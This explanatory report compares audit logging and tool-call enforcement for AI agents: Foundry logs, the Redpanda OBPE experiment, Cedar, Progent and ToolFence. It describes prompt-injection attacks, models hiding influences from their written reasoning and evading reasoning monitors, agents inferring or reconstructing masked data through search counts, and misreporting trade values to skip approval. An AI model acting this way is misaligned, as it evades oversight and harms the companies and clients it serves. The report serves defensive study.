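
The user ID in a log entry belongs to the account whose permissions the platform used. If the agent uses the technician's account, the required fields look the same as if the technician had closed the alerts by hand. If it uses a service user's account, an auditor can recognise the agent's work but cannot tell which technician asked for it.

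Palantir's documentation is inconsistent about which arrangement applies to Microsoft Copilot Studio. *Authentication and authorization* gives it as an example of an integration that should use a service user, but Palantir's guide to agent configuration says Copilot Studio supports only acting for individual users. A company relying on the log for accountability would do well to submit a test action and check whose ID the log records.

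Scheduled or triggered work can also make it unclear who acted. An *automation* runs an action when a condition holds, for example when a new alert appears. Palantir runs the automation with its owner's permissions, and both the edit history and the audit logs name the owner, even if the owner was away when it ran. Anyone who changes the automation's condition or effects must first become its owner, and its edits from then on appear under the new owner's name.

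An application with a service user, rather than a person, can own an automation. This may cause problems if the application's permissions are tightly restricted. *[SOLVED] Run automations as a 3rd-party user with restricted scope* describes a failed update to such an automation, which the application owned but did not have permission to modify.

A separate account can also reduce what a security team sees. Foundry's audit log export includes entries for users who belong to the customer's organisation, and service users usually do not belong to one. Palantir makes an exception for an application's service user if the application signs in with the service-to-service method and only the organisation that registered the application uses it. A company that gives its agent a separate identity to make auditing easier should check that this exception applies, because otherwise the agent's activity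 may be missing from the export.

When an agent uses a technician's account, an investigator who knows which access token the agent held could separate its requests from the technician's, because the audit logs have fields for the token, the session and the client software. A builder could also create a second Close Alerts action type for agents. Each action type has its own log, so the agent's and the technician's decisions would be in separate logs, as long as neither could use the other's version.

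Other vendors distinguish agents from users more directly. Salesforce's *Invocable Action Event Type* describes a log field for the source of each request, with "Agent Action" as one possible value. Palo Alto Networks says the audit data for its security assistant includes both the agent that ran an action and the user who invoked it. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends distinct identities for agents, saying that passing along the user's identity is not enough for clear attribution. A log with both identities is better than either of Palantir's arrangements because an auditor needs the agent's name to investigate the software and the user's name to find out what someone asked it to do.

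### Stated reasoning as evidence

The action log's required fields don't include a reason for the action. A builder could add a text parameter called "reason", have the agent fill it in, and log the value. Palantir says users of its chatbots can also open a view of the model's reasoning below a response. An auditor could read both, but a model can write a plausible explanation that leaves out what changed its decision.

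Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested how often a model's written reasoning mentions something that changed its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. In cases where the hint caused the model to switch to that answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. Still, an auditor shouldn't assume that something had no influence on an agent because the agent's explanation leaves it out. An agent that closed an alert because of a sentence in an email could write that the alert was a duplicate and never mention the email.

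A model's stated reasoning can be more informative when the model needs it to do the task. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues studied harmful tasks that models could not complete without writing out intermediate steps. Models could hide their intentions from a monitor that read those steps, but only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people. This is encouraging for monitoring attacks that take a lot of planning. Closing one alert takes almost no planning, so a model could do it without writing down anything revealing.

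An auditor who suspects the email can test its effect better by rerunning the agent than by reading the explanation. In a copy of the system, they can run the agent several times with the same inputs, then several times without the email. If the agent closes the alert only when the email is present, the email probably caused the action. Chen and colleagues did something similar with their hints. The test requires the original inputs and the same model, which is a strong reason to keep prompts and tool results for longer than a week.

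### Who can alter or delete the record

Palantir's *Edit History* calls the edit history "immutable" and says that end users cannot change or delete it, even if someone reverts the edits. But according to Palantir's instructions for enabling the feature, turning it off for an object type permanently deletes all of that type's existing records, after the user acknowledges a warning. A technician who works with alerts therefore cannot change or delete their edit history, but an administrator who configures the alert object type can delete it.

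Action log entries are objects in the ontology, so they can be changed in some of the same ways as other objects. If someone deletes the object type that holds the entries, the platform stops recording new ones and shows a warning in the action type's settings. Palantir's *How user edits are applied* describes a button that discards all user edits on an object type, for purposes such as clearing test data. The button would probably erase log entries, since they exist only because actions created them and Palantir lists no exception for logs. Builders can also write action types that delete objects, and might be able to write one that deletes log entries.

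An agent that only has the Close Alerts tool can do none of this. An agent that can modify the ontology could propose removing the log's object type, and under Foundry's default policy the developer who started the agent could approve the proposal alone. The action log is therefore much less protected than the append-only log in Clark and Wilson's model, or than logs in research systems such as Agentic Redux, whose ledger is proven to be append-only for programs. A company can reduce the risk by copying audit logs to a system that its ontology builders and their agents cannot modify. The copy would preserve evidence that someone deleted the log, but might not contain all the parameter values and context that the action log held.

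### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires logging for *high-risk* AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when a system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.

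The article says what the logs are for but mostly leaves their format open, and it doesn't require an explanation of each decision. A typed action log could supply much of the necessary record. But a company that kept records of only successful actions might struggle to meet the first purpose, since repeatedly refused actions can be an early sign of a dangerous agent.

The duty was due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products that already fall under EU safety law. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that closes alerts from a factory pump usually would not.

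Other articles of the Act require providers and users of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Foundry keeps its run history for seven days, so a company that relied on it to record what an agent read and wrote would need to export the data to comply.

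## Redpanda's policy boundary: instructions compared with typed enforcement

Palantir's documentation has no measurements of agents at work, but researchers at Redpanda have measured their own typed control layer. Redpanda sells data-streaming software and a control system for agents. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same written rules with and without a software check on their tool calls, and counted how often protected data or forbidden changes got through. They call the check *Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement* (OBPE) because the policy stays in software that the agent can neither read nor change.

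OBPE addresses cases where an agent's credentials allow more than its job requires. An agent asked to summarise the issues in one engineering project may hold a credential that can read many projects, and the issue tracker will accept a request for any of them. A person with the same credential would normally open only the issues they needed, but an agent can read everything the credential allows. Whatever it reads enters the model's *context*, the text the model works from, where a planted instruction can influence the next call.

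### How a call passes through the boundary

OBPE runs in a proxy, a program between the agent and the business system. For example, an agent might ask Jira, an issue tracker, for a list of open issues.

1. The platform attaches the agent's registered identity to the call, separately from anything the agent wrote. The proxy uses this identity to select a policy, so an agent cannot pretend to be one with more access.
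2. A *connector* translates the call into typed terms: the *principal* making the request, the action, the *resource* it concerns, and the records and fields involved. Here the action is `list` and the resource is the collection of issues.
3. The *gate* compares these terms with the policy and permits, denies or defers the call. A deferred call waits for a decision from outside the agent's reach, and Jira receives nothing in the meantime.
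4. Unless the gate denies the call, the proxy narrows it. It might restrict the query to one team's issues or lower the maximum number of records. In an update, it can remove fields that the agent may not change.
5. After a permitted call, Jira's response goes to the proxy, which drops forbidden records, removes or masks fields, and searches the remaining text for patterns such as login credentials. The model receives only what is left.

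OBPE controls read access in much more detail than Palantir's Ontology MCP. It can let an agent read an issue with the customer's email address removed, whereas a simple permission could only allow or refuse access to the whole record.

OBPE also reveals less when it refuses a request. The agent gets a general failure message that doesn't name the rule, which makes it harder for an attacker to rephrase the request to get around the rule, and harder for an honest agent to correct a mistake.

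The connector can apply policy only to data whose structure has been defined. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers, in which only 234 tools declared the structure of their output. For the rest, someone would have to write a schema and keep it consistent with what the server returns. If a connector leaves out a field or operation that matters to the policy, the company has to block that route or control it some other way.

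### The data owner's ceiling

Two policies can apply to each call. The party responsible for the data source writes the *owner policy*, which limits what any agent may do. An *agent policy* narrows those limits for one agent. Only the owner policy can make a call eligible to proceed, so a developer who writes a careless agent policy cannot give the agent access that the data owner withheld. Under Foundry's default approval policy, by contrast, a developer with the right permissions can approve their own change to an action type.

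The proxy combines the two policies by taking the stricter result at each stage. Suppose the owner policy lets agents list issues that match a query *q*, returns at most *n* records, and shows the fields in a set *F*<sub>S</sub>. The agent policy adds a condition *t* that limits the list to one team, a cap of 100 records, and its own set of fields *F*<sub>A</sub>. The agent then gets:

- records that satisfy both *q* and *t*;
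- at most min(*n*, 100) of them;
- only the fields in both *F*<sub>S</sub> and *F*<sub>A</sub>.

None of these can exceed what the owner allowed. If T(Π) is the set of exchanges that a plan Π permits, Millstone and colleagues prove that

T(Π<sub>owner and agent</sub>) ⊆ T(Π<sub>owner</sub>).

They also prove that the order of the rules does not affect the plan. Both proofs assume that every call passes through the proxy, that the connector describes it correctly, and that the policies and the data they use stay fixed during the decision.

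The ceiling depends on the owner policy being correct. If the data owner forgets to restrict a field containing medical details, the proxy will let agents read it unless their own policies exclude it. The guarantee also covers only added restrictions, so a new permit rule in the owner policy can raise the ceiling for every agent. Changes to that policy therefore need the most careful review.

### The experiment

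Millstone and colleagues wrote 71 tasks for mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, a system that companies use to manage IT requests. The prompt contained six rules for handling data. In the main comparison, agents had the same tasks, prompt and records, and either called the mock systems directly or went through OBPE. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Including several secondary comparisons, the researchers tested 17 combinations of model and configuration and ran each task three times in each, for a total of 3,621 trials.

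A *trace failure* occurred when protected data entered the model's context, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or a forbidden change took effect. Ordinary code checked the records of each trial for trace failures, and language models judged whether the agent had fulfilled the task. A trial counted as *safe and useful* if the agent completed the permitted work using the expected tools, with no trace failure and no other disclosure of a protected fact. The table gives the results across all four models, with the main judge's scores in the last two rows.

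| Outcome | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt and OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered the context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

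These percentages count every trial equally, which gives too much influence to scenarios with many related tasks. The tasks fall into 35 clusters of related scenarios, of which 23 contain a single task and the largest contains 12. With each cluster weighted equally, OBPE reduced trace failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). Safe and useful completion rose by 21.8 points (9.5 to 35.2) according to the main judge and 19.1 points (6.9 to 32.2) according to a second judge. These estimates are better than the gaps in the table, and they are still large. The reduction in trace failures ranged from 32.4 to 49.3 points across the four models.

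The prompt rules made agents much more discreet in their answers, but they hardly affected what agents read and only slightly reduced forbidden changes. This is a serious weakness for agents that change records, because a discreet answer does not reverse a forbidden change.

The trace-failure measure, however, favours OBPE. If an agent opens an issue it needs and the issue contains a secret, Jira returns the secret too. The trial then counts as a failure even if the agent never repeats the secret, and no prompt rule could have removed it from Jira's response. This exposure can matter because the secret has reached the model and could end up in a later tool call. But for a company mainly worried about what users see, the more relevant measure is exact values in answers, which fell from 3.7% to 0.2%. The safe and useful score favours OBPE in the same way, because a trial with any trace failure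 cannot count as safe.

Most of the 18-point drop in task fulfilment could come from the 12 tasks that OBPE was supposed to deny (ten) or defer (two). Agents fulfilled none of these, and they make up 17% of the 71 tasks. Agents fulfilled 71.7% of the 54 tasks in which OBPE was supposed to alter the request or response, and 90.0% of the five it was supposed to leave alone. Five tasks are far too few to show how often the boundary would obstruct ordinary work.

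In 20 of the tasks, another model, Claude Opus 4.7, played an attacker that could change its approach after each reply. The attacker caused a trace failure in 173 of 231 completed runs with prompt rules alone, and in 2 of 227 with OBPE added. All of the models are now old, and a newer agent might follow the six rules more faithfully, but it would still receive whatever Jira returned.

### Which controls made the difference

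Millstone and colleagues also tested OBPE's controls with Claude Sonnet 4.6 by adding them one layer at a time. With only the prompt rules, 38.1% of trials had no trace failure. Controls on which calls could run and which records could come back raised this to only 46.7%. Removing fields from those records then raised it to 69.4%, and masking other fields and guarding updates raised it to 88.6%. Searching the remaining text for sensitive patterns raised it to 100%.

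More than half of the trials still had a failure under controls on calls and records, mostly because permitted records contained protected fields. A system such as Progent, which attaches permissions to individual tools and does not edit their responses, would have the same problem with these tasks. The 100% figure does not guarantee the same result on other data, because a pattern can miss a secret written in an unexpected form.

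The researchers also tested a reviewer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which read the agent's messages and could replace unsafe ones. With the reviewer, the trace-failure rate was 58.6%, close to the 61.9% for prompt rules alone, because the reviewer acted only after the agent had read the data and made its changes. The reviewer also required 930 extra model calls. A reviewer that examined tool calls before they ran might do better.

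### Information that got past the boundary

In four of the 1,065 trials with full OBPE, the agent's answer contained a protected email address that had never entered its context. The agent had inferred the address from a person's visible name and the company's usual address format. In some of these trials, the agent gave the address while explaining why it would not disclose it. Removing a value from the data an agent receives doesn't protect it if the model can infer it from what remains.

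Another agent learned parts of hidden email addresses by counting search matches. OBPE masked the addresses in the results but still let the agent search by them. The agent got two matches for addresses containing "@partner", then one each for "yara" and "singh". With enough queries, an agent could probably reconstruct a whole address letter by letter. The trace measure recorded no failure in this trial because the exact address never appeared, and the two judges disagreed about how much the agent had disclosed.

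Database researchers described this kind of attack in the 1970s, showing that a series of permitted statistical queries could reveal facts about one person. Banning searches on hidden fields would stop the attack but would also break legitimate policies that use a hidden field to decide which records to show, so the proxy would have to distinguish the policy's conditions from the agent's. It could also round the counts, refuse to count very small groups, or limit how many related queries an agent can make. Millstone and colleagues tested none of these defences. Limiting related queries would require the proxy to keep a record of earlier calls. ChainCaps and DelegateGuard take up this problem for cases where permitted steps add up to a forbidden result.

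### What Redpanda did not test

All four authors work for Redpanda, which has a commercial interest in the result. They built the tasks, policies and mock systems, and they chose tasks to which the policy would usually apply. They released the prototype, the transcripts and the analysis code, so other researchers can check the calculations or run the experiment with different tasks.

The prototype is simpler than Redpanda's commercial version. The experiment did not cover that version, live Jira and ServiceNow systems, connections through MCP, the delay that the proxy adds, or rules that depend on earlier events, such as a daily spending limit. The prototype can hold a call for approval but cannot send it afterwards, and it saves only part of the call, omitting, for example, the query parameters. A working approval system would have to save the complete request and send exactly what the approver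 saw.

The boundary depends on the software behind it, as a fault in the mock systems shows. In 116 trials of the main comparison, a mock system mishandled the query after the proxy had combined the agent's conditions with the policy's. In 65 of those trials, the fault made the search broader than it should have been. Excluding all 116 barely changes the result, and trace failures still fall by 40.5 points. But in a real deployment, a proxy that adds the right condition achieves little if the database ignores it and no later filter removes the extra records.

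### Records that the agent does not write

Redpanda's policy boundary emits an audit record with its decision on each call, so an auditor should be able to find denied requests, which Palantir's action log doesn't record.

*The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller record in Redpanda's Agentic Data Plane, the product built around this approach. In the demonstration, three agents research markets, recommend trades and place orders for separate clients. The platform records every model call, tool call, message between agents and human approval, and links them from the first research query to the broker's confirmation. An investigator could therefore trace a bad trade back to the text the agent had read, which is difficult in Foundry. The paper calls the record tamper-proof but assumes that the platform and its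 administrators are trustworthy. It demonstrates the system but does not measure how well it resists attack.

The demonstration applies typed limits well when an agent asks for a client's holdings. The gateway, not the agent, supplies the client's identity, so a confused agent cannot ask for another client's portfolio. The rule for approving large trades seems weaker. The platform sends a trade to a person if its estimated value exceeds a threshold. Akidau and colleagues say an agent cannot avoid approval by misreporting the value, because the platform checks it after the agent has finished. But the estimate comes from the agent's recommendation, and they do not describe an independent calculation. If there isn't one, an agent that reports a $50,000 trade as $500 could avoid approval.

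### Cedar and automated policy analysis

OBPE's permit and deny rules are written in Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, designed it so that companies could keep access rules separate from application code and check them automatically. In Cedar, the conditions from the earlier refund example could look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"IssueRefund", resource is Order)
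when { resource.paid && context.amount <= resource.amountPaid };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"IssueRefund", resource is Order)
when { context.amount > 200 && !context.managerApproved };
```

`resource` is the order, and `context` holds other facts about the request. Cedar denies a request unless a `permit` rule matches it, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides any `permit`. An unapproved $250 refund on a $300 order matches both rules, so Cedar denies it. The shop's software has to supply `managerApproved` itself, since an agent that could set this value could approve its own refunds.

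A Cedar schema resembles the part of an ontology that access rules need. It lists the object types, their attributes and relations, and which actions apply to which types. A validator uses the schema to find mistakes in the rules, such as a reference to an attribute that doesn't exist.

Cedar can also check a policy against every possible request, while ordinary testing covers only the requests someone thought to try. It translates the policy into a logical formula, then uses a *solver*, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, to check whether any request would break a given property. Cutler and colleagues left general loops and some other features out of the language so that the solver could always, in principle, reach an answer. In their tests, translation and solving together took 75 milliseconds on average.

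AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives an example from a photo-sharing application. The original rule lets people view their own photos and other people's public ones. A developer splits it into three simpler rules, one of which forbids access to private photos. The analysis shows that the new version is stricter, even though it looks equivalent. Owners can no longer see their own private photos, which tests using only public photos would have missed.

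This kind of analysis could be useful for agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that checks agents' tool calls against Cedar policies. Staff can write a rule in ordinary language, and software converts it to Cedar. The conversion could produce a valid rule that means something slightly different from what they intended. Comparing the new policy with the previous one would show which requests it newly allows, though a person still has to decide whether the company should allow them.

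The analysis covers less of OBPE. It can check the permit and deny rules, but not the additions that Redpanda uses to remove fields and mask values. It therefore could not distinguish two policies that permit the same calls if one shows email addresses and the other hides them. The released prototype also lacks the required typed Cedar schema, so Millstone and colleagues did not run the analysis.

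### Why a series of permitted changes is harder to check

Cedar's analysis covers one request at a time under fixed rules. An administrator may also want to know whether a series of permitted requests could give someone access they should not have. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no algorithm can answer this question for every system.

They represented permissions as a table, called an *access matrix*. Each row is a user or program, each column is an object such as a file, and each cell lists the rights the user or program has over the object. A *command* checks that certain rights are present, then changes the table by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying users and objects. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it. A right *leaks* when a command adds it to a cell that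 did not contain it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, can leak a particular right.

Harrison and colleagues proved the result by showing that such a table can imitate any Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each square of the tape becomes a row in the table, and ownership rights link each square to the next. Other rights represent the symbol in each square, the machine's position and its state. Each step of the machine becomes a command that changes these rights, and creating a new row extends the tape. One right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Since no algorithm can predict for every Turing machine whether it will reach that state, no algorithm can decide safety for every access system.

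If commands cannot create anything, the table has a finite number of possible states, and an algorithm can always find the answer, though it may take impractically long. The problem is also decidable if each command performs only one operation, but few real systems qualify because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two. Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, including one in the proof about single-operation commands. The main result still holds, and they extended it to other definitions of safety.

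Palantir's action types can raise the same question, as with the agent that lowered an alert's priority in order to close the alert. An ontology with hundreds of action types, some of which create objects or run custom code, could contain many such routes. Harrison and colleagues stressed that their result does not rule out proving that a particular system is safe. A company can examine its own action types, which is much easier if agents cannot edit the properties that important conditions depend on.

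Redpanda's proof largely avoids the problem because it applies to each call separately. It extends to a whole run only while the policies and the information behind each decision stay fixed. Suppose a policy lets a manager's agent see only the issues assigned to the manager's team but reassign any issue. The agent could assign a hidden issue to a team member and then read it. Neither call would exceed the owner's ceiling, although the data owner probably didn't intend the result.

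### An ontology supplied as context

Tuan and Sanyal describe a platform, Foundation AgenticOS, that uses its ontology differently. Their experiments, first posted in April 2026, tested whether a model gives better answers when it reads the ontology, but did not test whether software can stop a bad action.

Agents answered 50 questions about business terms, performance measures, regulations and workplace roles. Some received no domain information. Others read either eight plain paragraphs drawn from the ontology's source documents or a structured version of the ontology. In a fourth setup, agents read the ontology and a quality judge scored their answers without changing them. On Claude Sonnet 4, the average score out of 1 was 0.58 with no information, 0.83 with plain paragraphs, 0.77 with the ontology, and 0.80 with the ontology and the judge.

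The ontology therefore helped, but ordinary text containing similar information did at least as well. The difference was not statistically significant on any measure for this model. With another model, Gemma 4, the ontology was significantly better than plain text at keeping agents to their assigned roles. Much of the benefit seems to come from giving the model information it lacks, whatever the format. The gains were largest for Vietnamese banking and insurance, where the models probably had less prior knowledge.

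Extra context could also make answers worse. On a question about the payment card industry's security standard, the score fell from 1.00 without the ontology to 0.42 with it. Tuan and Sanyal suggest that the added text displaced knowledge the model already had. The scores are uncertain because Claude Sonnet 4 graded all the answers, including its own, and no human experts checked the grades.

This kind of context can help where typed enforcement cannot, such as choosing between two eligible orders, because a model that better understands the shop's terms and procedures may choose the right one. However, the experiments don't show that an ontology in the prompt can restrain an agent, because Tuan and Sanyal scored written answers and included no attackers or forbidden tool calls.

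Millstone and colleagues point out that hiding a tool is not enough if the agent can still call it. AgenticOS's tool filter therefore enforces a limit only if the software that runs the tools also refuses calls to hidden tools.

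## Progent and ToolFence: permissions attached to individual tools

Redpanda's proxy needs a connector for each business system, and Palantir's action types need a model of the business. A company can instead attach a permission to each tool its agent already has. The simplest form is a list of tools the agent may call. According to Anthropic's documentation, its software-writing agent, Claude Code, has a mode that allows only tools the user approved in advance.

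Like AgentDojo's tool filter, a list of allowed tools cannot stop an attack that uses a tool the agent needs for its job. If an agent pays bills, the list must include the payment tool, and the agent can then pay anyone any amount.

### Asking the user to approve

Another simple control is to ask the user before a call runs. In the version that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes, Claude Code asks by default before it runs commands or modifies files. The user can catch mistakes that no rule covers, but only by reading the request. Anthropic found that frequent requests lead to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

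Users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests, according to Anthropic figures discussed in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives a later figure of 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

A test with dangerous commands is better evidence. The website Hyrax reports that human testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh.

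A classifier, a model that labels commands as dangerous or safe, blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands (89%) and let the other 116 through. Anthropic, which benefits when its agent runs longer without interruption, has since made this kind of automatic review the default on several of its plans.

The figures come from software development, and a manager who reviews two large refunds a day may be more careful. But a company that makes staff confirm every action, as Palantir's products allow, shouldn't count on them to notice a wrong account number. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that people review more carefully when the agent asks less often and about something larger. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, because the name of a familiar service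 isn't enough to judge an action by.

### Progent's rules on arguments

A rule on a tool's arguments can settle many of these cases without a person. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, designed a small language for such rules. A policy for a payment tool could look like this:

```
allow send_money
when { recipient in ["BILLPAY-01", "LANDLORD-07"] and amount <= 500 }
fallback request user inspection
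priority 1
```

The agent can pay up to $500 to either account. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, so a payment to another account triggers the *fallback*. Here, the fallback asks the user what to do. A fallback can also stop the agent or return a message explaining the refusal, so the agent can try something else.

When several rules cover the same tool, Progent checks them in order of priority and applies the first one that matches the call. At equal priority, it checks `forbid` rules first. A high-priority `allow` can therefore override a prohibition that someone else wrote, whereas in Cedar a matching `forbid` always wins. To help catch mistakes, a solver warns the rule writer when two rules for the same tool can match the same call.

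The conditions can use only fixed values and the arguments of the current call, so twelve payments of $500 to the landlord would each pass unless a developer also arranged for the policy to tighten after the first one.

Developers write general rules, such as a ban on deleting databases. Rules for a particular task are harder to write in advance because they depend on what the user wants, so Progent can have a language model write them. The model writes the first set from the user's request and the list of tools before the agent has read any outside text, which protects these rules from instructions planted in that text.

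Some tasks need information that the agent finds only after it starts work. Suppose a user asks the agent to send money to Apple, based on past transactions. The initial policy may have to allow any recipient, because the request does not include Apple's account number. Once the agent has found the number, Progent can narrow the policy to that account. In another task, an agent collecting employees' hobbies from Slack finds a link to a blog, and the policy has to widen before the agent can open the page.

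Progent makes these updates in two steps. A model first decides, without seeing the tool's result, whether an update may be necessary. If so, a model reads the result and rewrites the task's rules. The second step exposes the policy to any text an attacker has placed in the result.

### What the Progent tests found

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo in 2025, using GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the task rules. The attack success rate fell from 41.2% to 2.2%, while utility without an attack fell from 79.4% to 76.3%. The simpler tool filter had an attack success rate of 8.4% and a utility of 66.0%. Progent's rules on arguments blocked more attacks and preserved more utility than the filter because they could restrict how the agent used a tool without removing it.

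The researchers let agents use common read-only tools freely in this test. The results therefore provide little evidence about the exposure that Redpanda measured, where protected data reaches the model through a permitted read.

On Agent Security Bench (ASB), where an attacker can add a malicious tool to the agent's toolset, rules written by the model reduced attack success from 70.3% to 7.3%. Rules written by people reduced it to zero by allowing only trusted tools. This guarantee covers only attacks that need an untrusted tool, as every attack in this test did.

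Updates helped when a strong model made them. With GPT-4o, they raised utility on the Slack tasks from 61.9% to 90.5% and cut attack success on the banking tasks from 9.7% to 2.8%. With Llama 3.3 70B writing the rules, updates raised attack success on the banking tasks from 2.1% to 31.9%. The software enforced the rules equally strictly in both cases, but the weaker model wrote rules that allowed the attacks.

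Shi and colleagues also tried attacks aimed at the updates. One added a generic sentence telling the model to permit the tools or arguments that the attacker needed. Across all tasks, attack success rose to at most 4.0%, but on the banking tasks, in which agents move money, this sentence raised it from 2.8% to 12.5%.

A revised version of Progent can ask the user to approve updates. In one test, Shi and colleagues assumed a careful user who would refuse to add an attacker's account to the permitted recipients. In another, they simulated a user who approved everything, and reported that attacks on the update process still had only a marginal effect. The user who approves everything is probably more realistic, given how people respond to Claude Code's requests.

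*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that these guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write, and that a malicious tool result may cause an update to relax those policies. Progent doesn't control the agent's text replies or stop attacks that stay within what the task requires, such as persuading an agent to choose one hotel over another. A 2026 comparison with SecureGARD, an ontology that checks each tool call, gives more recent scores for Progent.

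Checking calls against the rules took about 0.002 seconds per task. Using a model to write and update the rules took much longer, and the average task time rose from 4.5 seconds to 13.25.

### The right tool with the wrong recipient

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the company named in a bill, but an attacker's email tells the agent to use a different account. The agent calls the expected tool with the expected amount but the wrong recipient. A rule listing permitted recipients can stop this only if someone knows the right account in advance or adds it safely later.

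*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) addresses this problem by controlling where each argument in a tool call may come from. Li, Cao and Xiao sorted AgentDojo's 629 pairs of user task and attack by the tools involved. In 524 pairs, the attack needed a tool that the user's task did not. In 85, it used the same tools with different arguments, and almost half of these were banking tasks. The remaining 20 fit neither description.

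Before the agent reads anything from outside, a model turns the user's request into a set of permissions. Each permission names a tool, limits how many times the agent may use it, and assigns a source to each argument. Li and colleagues call these permissions capabilities, though they are closer to policy entries than to capabilities in the older sense of unforgeable references.

| Source | What the software checks | Example |
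|---|---|---|
| Attested | The value equals one in the user's request or a trusted record | The amount, if the user wrote "$100" |
| Derived | The value appears in the output of a specified tool during this session | The account number, from the bill |
| Free | Nothing, because the argument does not affect who gets what | The wording of a payment note |

Ordinary code then checks every call. It allows the payment only if the task has reached the right stage, the tool and its effect match a permission, each argument comes from its assigned source, and the permission has at least one use left. If the attacker's account number appears only in the email, the code blocks the payment because the number didn't come from its assigned source.

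Li and colleagues describe this code as a *Petri net*, a model in which tokens move between places when certain conditions hold. Permissions and tool results are tokens in separate places. A tool result can supply a value that an existing permission requires, but it cannot become a permission.

The code sets aside one use of the permission before the payment runs. If the payment succeeds, that use is used up, so an agent that repeats the call cannot pay twice. If the payment provably did not happen, the agent gets the use back. If the outcome is unclear, for example after a lost connection, the use stays on hold until the outcome is known.

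The software also keeps a ledger of permissions, tool results and uses, and records refusals for audit. An auditor could use the ledger to find which source supplied the account number for a payment, which Palantir's action log would not record.

An initial set of permissions can leave out a step that the task needs, such as searching a drive for the file the user mentioned. When an agent attempts such a step, a separate model compares it with the user's request and can approve a new permission. The agent then has to make the call again, and the code checks it like any other. The ledger and the checks are deterministic, but a model decides both the initial permissions and any later additions.

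### How well ToolFence worked

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks that cover different routes of attack. These are the results for agents running on Qwen3-max:

| Benchmark | Where the attack text was | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ToolFence | Utility without attack, no defence | Utility without attack, ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Emails, files and other tool results | 21.2% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
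| ASB | Tool results and the agent's stored memory | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | Several records that the agent reads in turn | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

The AgentLAB result matters most for companies that give agents long tasks. The attacker spreads a false justification across search results, emails and calendar entries, so that the harmful step looks like a necessary part of the work. The reviewing model can then approve a permission that is too broad. Attack success was higher on Llama 3.3 70B, at 38.3%. The attackers had prepared their text in advance using a different model and could not adapt it to ToolFence, so a determined attacker may succeed more often.

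They also show that a defense can do well on AgentDojo and badly on another benchmark. With Qwen3-max, the simple tool filter let through 1.5% of attacks on AgentDojo but 40.4% on AgentLAB. Li and colleagues did not test Progent, so the low attack success rate reported for it in 2025 may not hold against long attacks.

ToolFence tests its components by removing them one at a time and running ASB on Llama 3.3 70B. Removing the checks on arguments raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the ability to add permissions during a task hardly changed security, but the fixed permissions blocked so much legitimate work that agents under attack completed only 35.8% of their tasks, compared with 44.3% for the full system and 40.1% with no defence.

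In a separate test, ToolFence admitted 5 of 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from one banking task in which the user's own request listed the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. The number came from the permitted source, so the check passed. The same weakness could affect the bill. If an attacker can add a second account number to it, both numbers come from the right file, and checking the source may not show which one the company should pay.

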